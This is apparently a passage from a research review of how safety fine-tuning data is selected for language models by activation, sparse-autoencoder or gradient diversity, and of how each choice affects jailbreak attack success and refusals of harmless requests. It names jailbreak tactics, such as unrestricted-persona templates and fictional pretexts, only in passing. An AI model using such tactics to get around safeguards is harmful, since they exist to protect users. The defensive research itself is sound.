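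To see whether these simulated activations resemble real attacks, Chen and colleagues found the ten main directions of variation for each of six attack families. They defined a simulated activation $h$'s coverage of family $a$ as the share of its squared length that lies in that family's directions, $\lVert P_a h\rVert^2/\lVert h\rVert^2$, where $P_a$ projects onto those directions. They averaged this over the 20 best-matching activations. During training on Llama-3-8B, coverage of the real attacks rose as those attacks succeeded less often. When they limited the search to directions that produce a fixed compliant opening, coverage levelled off early and the final defence was weaker.

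This is indirect evidence for spreading out training data. Coverage and robustness both improve as training proceeds, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other, and Chen and colleagues do not present the correlation as proof of causation. Their measure also increases with closeness to the test attacks, which is relevance rather than diversity. The defence also raised refusals of harmless borderline questions on Llama-3-8B from 7.4 to 16.6 percent.

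### DOG-DPO and the direction of a preference

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, selected preference pairs instead of single prompts. A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Zhang and colleagues represent each pair by the difference between the model's last-layer activations for the two answers, averaged over their tokens:

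$$z_i=h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)$$

Two pairs whose differences are parallel push the model in approximately the same direction, so the second pair adds little. This assumes that the model's preferences respond to nearby activations in the same way.

The pool combined 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets. Half came from the largest, CValues, whose 50 main directions of variation form the anchor subspace. Some of these directions correspond to refusing help with fraud or violent crime. Each of the other datasets also has 50 main directions, and the part of these that lies outside the anchor subspace becomes that dataset's residual subspace. This keeps a small dataset's distinctive content from being lost among the dominant directions of a large one.

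A pair's features $\phi_i$ are its squared coordinates along these directions, and $q_i$ is the length of that feature vector. In the residual part, a weight reduces the influence of pairs that are unusual for their dataset, a safeguard that plain farthest-point sampling lacks. But squaring removes the sign, so two pairs that point in opposite directions get the same features, which fits poorly with selecting by direction.

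The selection rule favours sets for which the following matrix has a large determinant:

$$L_{ij}=q_i q_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For two pairs with $q=1$ and similarity $k$, the determinant is $1-k^2$, which is 0.99 when $k=0.1$ but only 0.19 when $k=0.9$. The method adds pairs one at a time, weighting the gain in the log determinant by 0.9 and $q_i$ by 0.1. The main experiments select either 10,000 pairs or 30,000 pairs (11.6 percent of the pool).

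### What DOG-DPO gained

Four of the six tests that Zhang and colleagues call safety benchmarks measure attack success: AutoDAN, WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. The other two, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, serve as measures of utility. The table gives the average attack success rate over the four, in percent.

| Training pairs | Gemma 1B, 10,000 | Gemma 1B, 30,000 | Llama 3B, 10,000 | Llama 3B, 30,000 |
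|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.1 | 30.8 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| k-means | 28.7 | 25.2 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Reward-model filter | 32.6 | 28.4 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| DOG-DPO, no diversity term | 27.3 | 23.1 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| DOG-DPO | 23.5 | 22.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

Before this training, the rates were 38.5 percent for Gemma and 25.4 percent for Llama. After training on the whole pool, they were 25.6 percent and 2.3 percent. DOG-DPO also beat two other baselines: DEITA, which uses a language model to score the examples, and Laser, which samples from strata of the data.

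DOG-DPO selection beats random selection by up to 15 points on Llama, far more than the usual variation between training runs. Over-refusal doesn't explain the gap, since the Llama model refused 15.7 percent of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones after DOG-DPO selection and 16.0 percent after random selection. The random result is still odd, because tripling the random set from 10,000 to 30,000 pairs hardly changed it, although the whole pool worked very well. Zhang and colleagues list only one random seed, so further random draws would be especially useful.

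The diversity term lowered attack success by 3.8 points on Gemma and 4.8 on Llama at 10,000 pairs. At 30,000 pairs the difference was half a point or less, too small to distinguish from noise. The version without the term also ranks pairs differently, so even the larger differences can't be attributed to diversity alone.

Another ablation suggests that balance between the datasets may matter more. The version without the diversity term rescales its scores within each dataset, and at 30,000 pairs on Llama, AutoDAN succeeded 3.7 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs purely by $q_i$, without rescaling, AutoDAN succeeded 21.4 percent of the time. Neither version rewards diversity, so the rescaling is a plausible explanation for the difference.

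Balance between datasets could matter because one of the smaller ones, Egida, consists of examples for defending against jailbreaks. It supplies only 6,410 pairs, so a random set of 30,000 would contain about 740 of them. A method that gives each dataset its own directions may well select more, and training on more of these examples should make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, however diverse its activations are. The baselines don't include a random set with equal numbers from each source, which would test this. In instruction tuning, Ivison and colleagues found that this kind of balancing alone gained three points over random selection.

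The choice of anchor dataset mattered little, with no safety measure varying by more than 1.5 points across three datasets. DOG-DPO also outperformed random selection on Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhang and colleagues trained through a small set of added parameters. AutoDAN succeeded on about 1 of 520 prompts (0.2 percent) after DOG-DPO selection and about 34 (6.5 percent) after random selection. On WildJailbreak the rates were 3.5 and 7.0 percent, but that test has only 200 prompts, so the difference is seven answers.

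## Do sparse autoencoder features predict safety results better than text embeddings?

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison in safety tuning. They selected prompts from one pool by SAE features and by text embeddings, then trained the same model on each set. The model gave fewer unsafe answers after training on the SAE-selected prompts, while the embedding-selected prompts did little better than randomly chosen ones. But the two selection methods differed in more than whether they used SAE features or embeddings, and in another comparison, with heavier training, the advantage of SAE selection almost disappeared.

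### From active features to a selection rule

Li and colleagues ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B and encoded its layer-24 activations with LlamaScope, a public SAE. To find the features related to safety, they compared how often each feature is active in a safety dataset and in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. If $p_j$ is the share of a dataset's prompts that activate feature $j$, the feature's score is

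$$\text{Score}(j)=\log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}}-\log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

with a small added constant that keeps the logarithms finite. Any feature that scores above zero counts as a safety feature.

Log-odds can score a rare feature highly if it is much more common in safety prompts than in general instructions. A feature active in 1 percent of safety prompts and 0.01 percent of general instructions scores 4.6. A feature active in 60 percent of safety prompts and 50 percent of general instructions scores only 0.4, although the difference in percentage points is about ten times as large.

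The selection rule then builds the set one prompt at a time. At each step it adds the prompt $x$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|}$$

where $\text{NewCov}(x)$ is the number of safety features in $x$ that no chosen prompt has activated yet, and $|x|$ is the number of words. In the opening step, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked eighth, because it touches on fraud, legal loopholes and accountability in very few words. A 212-word request for an algorithm to justify violent protests ranked 18,773rd. Most of its text is harmless background, and it repeats one harmful idea three times.

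### Five sets of 1,200 prompts

Li and colleagues selected five sets of prompts from TRIDENT-Core, a synthetic dataset that used personas to vary its prompts. They drew the first set at random and chose the second to cover as few safety features as possible. For the third, they ran k-means on embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding, a text encoder. They chose the last two to maximize feature coverage, one with the division by word count and one without. The table gives unweighted averages, calculated from their results, of the unsafe rates (in percent) on six tests.

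| Selection rule | Three jailbreak tests | Three tests of plain requests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.8 | 4.4 | 13.1 |
| Lowest feature coverage | 22.7 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| k-means on text embeddings | 20.5 | 3.9 | 12.2 |
| Highest feature coverage | 15.4 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Highest coverage per word | 14.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 |

Embedding clusters lowered the overall average by 0.9 points relative to random selection, and coverage per word lowered it by 4.2. The lowest-coverage set had about the same average as the random one, consistent with its mixed results on the separate tests. Li and colleagues report one figure for each rule and test, with no repeated runs or error bars. If fine-tuning is as noisy here as it was in the models of Chang and colleagues, a lead between two single runs has to be about 6 points to be distinguishable from noise. The 7-point lead of coverage per word on jailbreaks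 would barely exceed that threshold, while the embedding clusters' lead of about 1 point would not. The small number of test prompts also adds some noise. On one jailbreak test, every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/155, so the 4.5-point lead there probably amounts to seven answers.

### What prompt length explains

Dividing by word count offsets the coverage rule's bias toward long prompts. Suppose a 200-word jailbreak would add 100 new features and a 20-word question would add 30. The plain coverage rule selects the jailbreak, but the corrected rule selects the question because it adds 1.5 features per word and the jailbreak adds only 0.5. The correction probably overcorrects in favour of short prompts, since long texts are repetitive and their feature counts grow more slowly than their word counts.

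Prompt length can explain most of the results on plain requests. The set of long prompts did worst, at 6.5 percent, perhaps because it had too few simple questions. The set with the highest coverage per word did best, at 3.0 percent. The lowest-coverage set came second, at 3.7 percent, and its prompts were probably also short, since short prompts activate few features.

Length can't account for the results on jailbreaks. One coverage rule favors longer examples and the other favors shorter ones, yet both cut the unsafe rate by 6 to 7 points. The lowest-coverage set, whose examples were probably also short, showed no such gain. This is the best evidence in the comparison that selecting by features helped, although random sets matched to each selected set's length distribution would have tested this more directly.

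### Space, filter and rule changed together

The SAE rule had two advantages over k-means that were unrelated to the representation space. It counted only features that the filter had marked as related to safety, whereas the embeddings also reflected general topic and vocabulary. It also chose examples with features the set still lacked, whereas k-means picks representative examples of each cluster. Li and colleagues offer both as possible reasons for their result. To isolate the effect of the space, they would have had to apply the same coverage rule to embedding clusters, or k-means to the SAE features.

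The filter may matter less than it seems, because it is very loose. By Li and colleagues' counts, prompts in TRIDENT-Edge, a companion dataset, activate 77,291 features, and the filter kept 54,390 of them, or 70 percent. A language model that read descriptions of the features marked 8,718 of the active ones as related to safety. The filter had kept 86 percent of those, not far above the 70 percent that a filter with no connection to safety would keep. The filter works better at the top of its ranking, where Li and colleagues judged 40 of the 50 highest-scoring features to be about safety. The other ten included features for beauty treatments and anime communities.

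Changing the filter also had little effect on safety. Li and colleagues rebuilt their whole dataset, Less is Safer (LIS), using the features that the language model had marked, about a sixth as many as before. The average unsafe rate rose from 4.4 to 4.5 percent on a LLaMA model and fell from 9.7 to 8.9 percent on a Qwen model. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 28 to 39 percent on LLaMA and from 16 to 19 percent on Qwen, but Li and colleagues had also used the new features to choose the seeds for the harmless half of the data.

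The selection rule is a more likely source of the gain, and research on images supports this. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to choose training images. Replacing dense features with SAE features under the same rule improved results in five of six settings, but most of the method's gain came from the rule. Training on a tenth of the images in a bird-recognition dataset gave 42.9 percent accuracy with the paper's rule, 37.5 with an earlier rule that also used SAE features, and 35.6 with random selection.

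### The lead shrinks with heavier training

Li and colleagues trained the five models they compared lightly, with a learning rate of 1e-6. They chose this rate after a grid search over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, partly because it made differences between datasets easy to see. The search therefore favoured settings that would reveal a difference, but it did not tune them in favour of one selection rule, because it used a different set of training prompts.

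The paper's other experiments used a learning rate ten times higher, though with half as many updates. In those experiments, training on 2,400 random prompts from TRIDENT-Core lowered the average unsafe rate to 3.1 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for the random set in the comparison. The models in the comparison had therefore learned only part of what they could from such data.

The heavier setting also includes a comparison roughly similar to the first. Training on 2,400 selected safety prompts gave nearly the same unsafe rate as training on a random sample from the same pool, TRIDENT-Edge. This may mean that good coverage helps a model learn faster but hardly changes how safe it ends up. However, the set size and pool differed from those in the first comparison, and both unsafe rates were so low that there was little room for improvement.

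Li and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates for the five-way comparison, so some of the lead there could come from a model that refuses more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

On Qwen, as on LLaMA, training on the complete LIS dataset led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but more unsafe answers than training on random TRIDENT-Core prompts. The LIS model refused 16 percent of harmless requests and had an unsafe rate of 9.7 percent, compared with 35 percent and 4.2 percent for the model trained on random prompts. On one set of jailbreaks, the unsafe rates were 26 percent for LIS and 12 percent for random prompts. The higher F1 score of LIS is therefore not evidence that SAE features predict robustness.

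### Would another SAE choose the same prompts?

Li and colleagues also continued training their SAE on a mixture of half safety text and half general text, then built the dataset again. Of the 2,400 examples in the new version, 914 exactly match examples in the original, although rewritten prompts would rarely match exactly even if they came from the same seed. The Qwen model's unsafe rate fell from 26.2 to 18.5 percent on one of the two main jailbreak tests and from 8.0 to 2.7 percent on the other. The LLaMA model improved slightly on one of these tests and not at all on the other, and it refused more harmless requests.

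The new SAE had features for familiar jailbreak templates, such as instructions to adopt an unrestricted persona. The SAE's training text included the test benchmarks' prompts, which made up 2.9 percent of the safety documents. The trained models never saw that text. However, the features may fit the tests unusually well, which would make the selected prompts more relevant rather than more diverse.

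Some SAE features change from one training run to the next, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites research in which these features carried little predictive signal, which makes the instability less of a concern. Unstable features can still affect a coverage count that includes tens of thousands of weakly relevant features, because the count gives them the same weight as stable ones.

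SAE selection also doesn't need features from the model being trained. Li and colleagues chose prompts with Llama's features and trained a Qwen model on them. In *Less is Enough*, which generates new training examples to activate missing features, a Qwen model scored 1.6 to 5.1 points higher with Llama's features than with its own. Used this way, an SAE works much like a text encoder, because a separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers. Any advantage over text embeddings would have to come from how the SAE breaks up a prompt's meaning, not from how the model being trained processes it.

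### Feature Activation Coverage

*Less is Enough* also asks whether coverage of SAE features predicts results across datasets. Its score, Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), compares a dataset with an anchor set, a collection of examples that stands in for the target task:

$$\text{FAC}=\frac{|F(Q)|}{|F(P)|}$$

$F(P)$ is the set of task-relevant features that at least one anchor example activates, and $F(Q)$ is the corresponding set for the dataset being tested. If the anchor set activates features for robbery, drug dealing, cheating in exams and self-harm, a dataset about robbery and drug dealing scores 0.5. Adding more kinds of robbery, or a hundred questions about sport, leaves the score at 0.5.

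For toxicity detection, the anchor set was 8,637 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some of which were attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour. GPT-4o mini summarized the ten passages that most strongly activated each feature and classified the feature as relevant to toxicity or not. Human annotators confirmed 84 percent of a sample of the features it had marked as relevant.

The researchers then listed the 214 relevant features that appear in the anchor set but not in their starting data, and generated examples to activate them. They report 81.78 percent coverage for the resulting data, which matches 175 of the 214 features. In practice, the score measures how many of the listed gaps a dataset fills.

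To test the data, the researchers trained a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B to label user queries as toxic or safe. They evaluated it on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real queries, 7.3 percent of which are toxic. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would get about 7 percent and a perfect classifier 100 percent. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with this score.

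| Diversity measure | Correlation with toxicity detection |
|---|---|
| FAC | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.57 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.58 |
| Share of distinct part-of-speech pairs | −0.66 |
| Three measures on text embeddings | weak and inconsistent |

The embedding measures were the total variance of the vectors, their mean pairwise cosine distance and the entropy of their clusters. FAC also correlated with results on the paper's other tasks, but less strongly (0.72 to 0.88).

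### Eight datasets and a score that knows the task

The correlations appear to come from the eight synthetic datasets that *Less is Enough* compares. With eight datasets, the 95 percent interval is about 0.65 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.93, and −0.7 to 0.7 for a correlation of zero. So FAC probably did predict these results better than an uncorrelated measure would, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

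The researchers built one of the eight datasets themselves to maximize FAC. It also had the best result, so this single data point strongly supports the correlation. A better test would leave it out and check whether FAC still correlates with the results across the other seven.

Unlike the embedding measures, FAC also uses information about what toxic text looks like, which comes from the anchor set and GPT-4o mini's judgments. It therefore combines relevance with diversity, while mean cosine distance increases with variety of any kind. An embedding measure could also combine the two, for instance by counting how many toxic anchor prompts have a close neighbour in the dataset, but *Less is Enough* doesn't test such a score. Its embedding measures also leave out the Vendi score and NovelSum, which did much better than mean distance in Yang and colleagues' experiments on general instructions.

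A smaller experiment is more persuasive because it varies coverage within one method. The researchers corrupted their own pipeline in four ways, for example by flipping a fifth of the relevance labels or swapping feature descriptions. Coverage fell from 81.8 percent to between 70.6 and 79.0 percent, and the detection score fell from 62.6 to between 58.9 and 61.8. Across the five versions, higher coverage always came with a higher score. However, the corrupted labels and descriptions also made the generated text less relevant, so lower coverage may not be the only reason the scores fell.

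*Less is Enough* comes closest to isolating the space with a control that applies a coverage objective to clusters of the model's hidden states.

| Guide for generating new examples | Detection score |
|---|---|
| No new examples | 39.0 |
| Under-represented clusters of hidden states | 45.6 |
| SAE features chosen at random | 50.6 |
| Missing, task-relevant SAE features | 62.6 |

Replacing clusters with random SAE features added 5 points, and targeting relevant features that were missing added another 12, so choosing which gaps to fill helped more than switching to SAE features. The 5-point gain could be due to chance, since the main results on this task have standard deviations of roughly 3 to 6 points. The control also used the model's own activations, so it doesn't show how the same procedure would work with clusters of text embeddings.

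### FAC Synthesis against embedding and gradient methods

FAC Synthesis, the paper's generation method, was also compared with Prismatic Synthesis, which Jung and colleagues designed to fill sparse regions of gradient space. Each method supplied the same number of new examples, about 200 for this task. FAC Synthesis scored 62.6 (standard deviation 4.4) and Prismatic Synthesis scored 52.1 (standard deviation 6.4). If these are averages over three runs, the gap of 10.5 points is a little over two standard errors.

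SynAlign, which *Less is Enough* cites as a method that maximizes distances between embeddings, came second at 58.8, only about one standard error behind FAC Synthesis. When the researchers froze the language model and trained only the classifier on top, FAC Synthesis scored 49.1, Prismatic Synthesis 45.4 and SynAlign 42.7, all with standard deviations below one point. FAC Synthesis scored highest in both setups, but Prismatic Synthesis, the gradient method, ranked above SynAlign only when the language model was frozen.

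This comparison is between complete methods, and again only the SAE method had a list of toxic features to target. Prismatic Synthesis favors examples whose gradients differ from those already present, whatever the subject. With a limit of 200 examples, any that add variety unrelated to toxicity leave less room for relevant ones. The 10-point gap is therefore weak evidence that SAE features are a better space than gradients. It also doesn't show how well G-Vendi predicts results, because the paper doesn't include that score among its diversity measures.

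### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Detecting toxic text also differs from resisting a jailbreak, because a chat model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Training data that helps a classifier detect unusual harms may not change how a chat model responds when someone asks for help with those harms under the pretext of writing fiction.

*Less is Enough* also tested reward models, which score answers to help train chat models. In safety-related conversations, a reward model chose the better of two answers 75.6 percent of the time after training with FAC Synthesis, and 69.3 percent after training with Prismatic Synthesis. This test is slightly closer to safety behaviour, but it still measures how well the model judges finished answers and doesn't involve attacking the model itself.

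*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, includes an experiment that measures attacks. The researchers looked for safety-relevant features that no example in a seed sample of WildJailbreak activated. They had a language model turn each feature's description into a plain harmful or harmless request and then into jailbreak-style versions, and kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. These prompts covered 99.74 percent of the target features, while the same number of synthetic safety prompts written without such targets left many uncovered.

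They then trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions plus various safety sets, each balanced between harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on prompts from WildJailbreak. The table gives the results in percent.

| Safety examples in training | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 |
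| 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-targeted synthetic | 24.0 | 20.5 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 |

*Qwen-Scope* reports that feature-targeted data raised safety accuracy from 72.00 to 77.75 percent. This accuracy averages the success rates on harmful and harmless prompts, and the whole gain comes from the harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded slightly more often after training on the feature-targeted data than after training on the untargeted data.

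All the rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test prompts of each kind. If so, the 4-point difference in attack success is only eight answers, about one standard error, and could easily be chance. The 15.5-point drop in refusals is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. So near-complete coverage of the target features made the model much less likely to refuse harmless requests, but there is no sign that it resisted attacks better.

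## What do gradients reveal about safety data?

No published study appears to have correlated the gradient diversity of safety data with robustness to held-out jailbreaks. Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi only on mathematics and language inference. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) comes closer, because it compares ways of selecting fine-tuning data to limit unintended changes to a model, and one of its baselines adapts Prismatic Synthesis to select for varied gradients. But it doesn't test whether gradient diversity correlates with robustness, and limiting unintended changes is a different goal from resisting new attacks.

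The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from work on how similar the gradients of safety examples are, and on filters that use gradients or activations to find ordinary training examples that erode safety.

### Safety gradients have few strong directions

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied gradients in three chat models that already had safety training. They compared the gradient for harmful requests paired with refusals to the gradients for mathematics and database queries. Most of a model's parameters belong to weight matrices, so they reshaped each gradient into matrices and applied singular value decomposition to each one. This method writes a matrix $G$ as a sum of simple patterns:

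$$G=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

The vectors $u_i$ have length one and are at right angles to one another, as are the $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each pattern, from largest to smallest. The share of the gradient in the $k$ strongest patterns is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

If a matrix has only two patterns, with strengths 3 and 1, the first accounts for 9/10 of it, because each pattern's share is proportional to its strength squared. The table gives the combined share of the ten strongest patterns, as a percentage.

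| Model | Safety | Mathematics | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 45 | 35 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 48 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90 | 32 | 40 |

The safety gradients are clearly more concentrated, but this doesn't show that different safety examples have similar gradients. In a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix, each token contributes $\delta x^{T}$ to the gradient, where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two contributions is $(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)(x_1\cdot x_2)$. If the two inputs are at right angles, this product is zero, even though each contribution is a rank-one matrix. The two examples would then be scored as completely different in a measure of diversity.

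*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) provides more relevant evidence because it stacks the gradients of many examples and measures how concentrated they are as a group. Gradients for harmful requests paired with refusals were concentrated in a few directions. Refusals tend to resemble one another, which could contribute to this concentration, so the paper also compared harmful and harmless requests with matched refusals, and separately subtracted each group's average gradient. Similar answers explained part of the concentration, but some remained after both controls.

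### One generic refusal in place of 64

Zhang and colleagues used their finding to protect models during fine-tuning. At each step, their method computes one gradient for the new task and one for a single safety example. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the strongest safety directions. They tested this on a Llama model trained on mathematics problems mixed with 100 harmful examples. The method reduced the share of harmful test requests that the model answered from 97.4 percent to zero, and left its mathematics accuracy almost unchanged (84.7 percent against 84.9).

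They then tried safety examples from 11 harm categories, including fraud, malware and privacy violations, as well as three generic examples and the average gradient of a mixed batch of 64. An example from one category nearly eliminated unsafe answers in that category, but the protection did not always extend fully to others. Each generic example worked almost as well as the batch in every category tested.

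A simple model can explain why one example was enough. Suppose each safety gradient is the sum of a part $s$ that all categories share and a part $c_i$ specific to its category:

$$g_i=s+c_i$$

If the specific parts are equally large and unrelated, averaging 64 examples shrinks them to an eighth of their size and leaves the shared part $s$ unchanged. A generic request has little category-specific content, so its gradient may be close to $s$ even without averaging.

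Zhang and colleagues also compared the main directions of a single example's gradient with those of the batch's gradient. The overlap was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Two random sets of ten directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.002. However, this measure uses only the $u_i$, which describe changes to a layer's output, and not the $v_i$, which depend on its input. Examples with different prompts and similar refusals could therefore score high even if their gradients are quite different.

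The wording of the answers could also explain part of the category results. In the published examples, refusals for specific categories usually name the harm, while generic refusals mostly mention safety or harm in general. Pairing every category's prompts with the same refusals would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the answer.

This experiment is also a poor test of diverse safety tuning, because the models had already learned to refuse and a single example only had to bring out that behaviour. It compared safety examples across harm categories but not across jailbreak tactics, which may have less in common with one another. One example isn't always enough even to preserve existing safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which also adjusts conflicting gradients, needed at least 100 safety examples when it used the ordinary training loss. Ten were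 enough when it instead trained the model to match the full output probabilities of a safe reference model.

### What a gradient diversity score might measure

A dataset that covers many harm categories can still get a low diversity score if those categories have similar gradients. Suppose a dataset has one example from each of 11 categories, and the cosine similarity between each pair of gradients is 0.8. Its Vendi score would be only 2.4. A dataset of 11 requests about a single harm would score 8.3 if the answers varied so much in style that the similarities were only 0.3.

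A high gradient diversity score could reflect differences in wording or answer style more than differences in harm. Researchers could check this by scoring the same prompts twice, first with their original answers and then with the same refusal for each. If most of the score disappears the second time, it came mainly from the answers. They could also subtract the average gradient before scoring, which would remove the component common to all refusals.

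Varying the answers in safety data may still make models safer. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on four safety datasets that ranged from one fixed refusal to answers in many styles. The more varied datasets produced safer models. Their theory attributes this to a quantity that depends partly on similarities between gradients. They did not measure that quantity because computing it is intractable for large models, so the experiment does not test a gradient diversity score.

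### Filtering out examples that erode safety

Zhang and colleagues also found that gradients from ordinary mathematics and coding data often point against the safety gradient. This helps explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, and it suggests that developers could find and remove the most damaging examples.

In an early study of such filters, *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) scored ordinary instructions by their similarity to known harmful examples, using either activations or gradients from a Llama 2 chat model. To check the scores, they trained copies of the model on 100 examples each. Copies trained on random examples from the Alpaca dataset gave harmful answers to 13 percent of test requests. That rose to 71 percent with the examples ranked riskiest by activations and 67 percent with those ranked riskiest by gradients. Gradients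 identified risky examples better on the Dolly dataset, where the rates were 53 percent for gradients, 32 percent for activations and 8 percent for random examples.

Gradient similarity to harmful examples did not reliably identify risky training data by itself. On Alpaca, training on the examples it ranked safest weakened safety as much as training on those it ranked riskiest. The ranking worked much better when He et al. subtracted each example's similarity to safe refusals of the same harmful requests. A model trained on the examples ranked safest then gave harmful answers only 4 percent of the time. The activation method didn't include this correction, so differences between the two methods' results can't be attributed only to the choice of gradients or activations.

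*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of correction to activations. Its filter, LARF, slightly strengthens and weakens each layer's weights to find the layer that most affects refusals. It then scores each training example by how much closer the example's activation at that layer is to those of unsafe answers than to those of safe refusals.

LARF, which uses activations, identified damaging examples better than He and colleagues' gradient method in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. GradSafe, another gradient method, beat LARF in two of the 18. These results show that activations can work very well for finding damaging examples, but LARF also differs from the gradient methods in which layer and how much of each answer it uses, so its advantage may not come from activations alone.

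In a more practical test, Li and colleagues checked whether removing the flagged examples protects a model. They removed 2,000 of the 10,000 examples in each of three datasets and trained three models on the rest. The table gives the average percentage of harmful test requests whose responses received the worst possible harmfulness rating.

| Examples removed | Coding | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
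| Random | 26.7 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
| Flagged by LARF | 21.3 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Flagged by gradient matching | 23.1 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Flagged by SEAL | 25.8 | 22.9 | 20.3 |

SEAL trains a separate model to rank the examples. LARF beat random removal in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset and tied in the ninth, but its average advantage was only 2.7 points. Gradient matching was no better than random removal on average. Finding the most damaging examples in a large pool is evidently easier than making a dataset much safer by removing a fifth of it.

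### Gradient size instead of variety

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) selects training examples by the size of their gradients, ignoring direction. The researchers fine-tuned models on four ordinary datasets in sequence. From each batch, they removed examples with unusually high or low loss, then kept the 20% of the batch with gradient sizes closest to the median. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four stages and three seeds.

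| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Moderate gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Training on fewer examples helped by itself, but choosing examples with moderate gradients helped much more. Examples with the smallest gradients protected safety best, possibly because they change the model least, but using them lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

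Bach and colleagues found that limiting the size of gradients during training reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2 percent. They argue from this that the content of the examples matters as well as the size of the training steps. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, whose rescaling partly cancels the effect of shrinking all the gradients.

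Answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the examples with the largest gradients and 202 tokens in those with the smallest. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions with brief factual answers. Bach and colleagues conclude that large gradients reflect a mismatch between the short target answers and the longer answers the model would normally give.

LARF shows nearly the opposite pattern. The Alpaca examples it flagged as most damaging had answers averaging 333 to 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the full dataset, and many were lists. A filter based on gradient size could therefore keep many examples that LARF would remove. The two studies used different datasets and training settings for these measurements, but their results make it unlikely that answer length or gradient size is a general measure of risk.

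*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size. To a first approximation, the damage an example does to safety is proportional to the size of its gradient times how directly that gradient opposes the safety gradient. A gradient of size 2 with a cosine of −0.9 to the safety gradient does more damage than one of size 10 with a cosine of −0.1, because the products are −1.8 and −1.0.

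Gradient size also doesn't measure variety. A thousand copies of one example can have gradients of the same size as a thousand examples whose gradients point in different directions. This filter's success is therefore not evidence for or against choosing safety data by gradient diversity.

### The cost of gradients

Activations require only a forward pass, in which the model reads the text. Gradients also require a backward pass, which roughly triples the computation. The practical difference can be larger because ordinary training sums the gradients in a batch, while a filter needs a separate gradient for each example. Li and colleagues measured the resources needed to filter Alpaca with Llama-3.1-8B.

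| Method | Hours | GPUs | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | 0.5 | 1 | 18.4 GB |
| Gradient matching | 3 | 4 | 27.8 GB |
| GradSafe | 5.3 | 1 | 48 GB |
| SEAL | 6 | 8 | 36 GB |

Gradient matching took 12 GPU-hours, 24 times as many as LARF, not counting the time needed to compress the gradients. Storing uncompressed gradients would be impractical. One gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB at 16-bit precision, so the gradients for Alpaca's 52,000 examples would take up more than 800 TB. Compressing each gradient to 1,024 numbers reduces the total to about 0.2 GB.

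Gradients from a small model can take less computation than activations from a large one. A forward and backward pass through a model with half a billion parameters takes about 3 billion operations per token, while a forward pass alone through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion. G-Vendi uses this approach, but nobody appears to have tested whether a small model's gradients are equally informative about safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces lost safety back to training examples, instead saves computation by choosing which layers to use based on how much each requires.

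### How far the results carry over to other models

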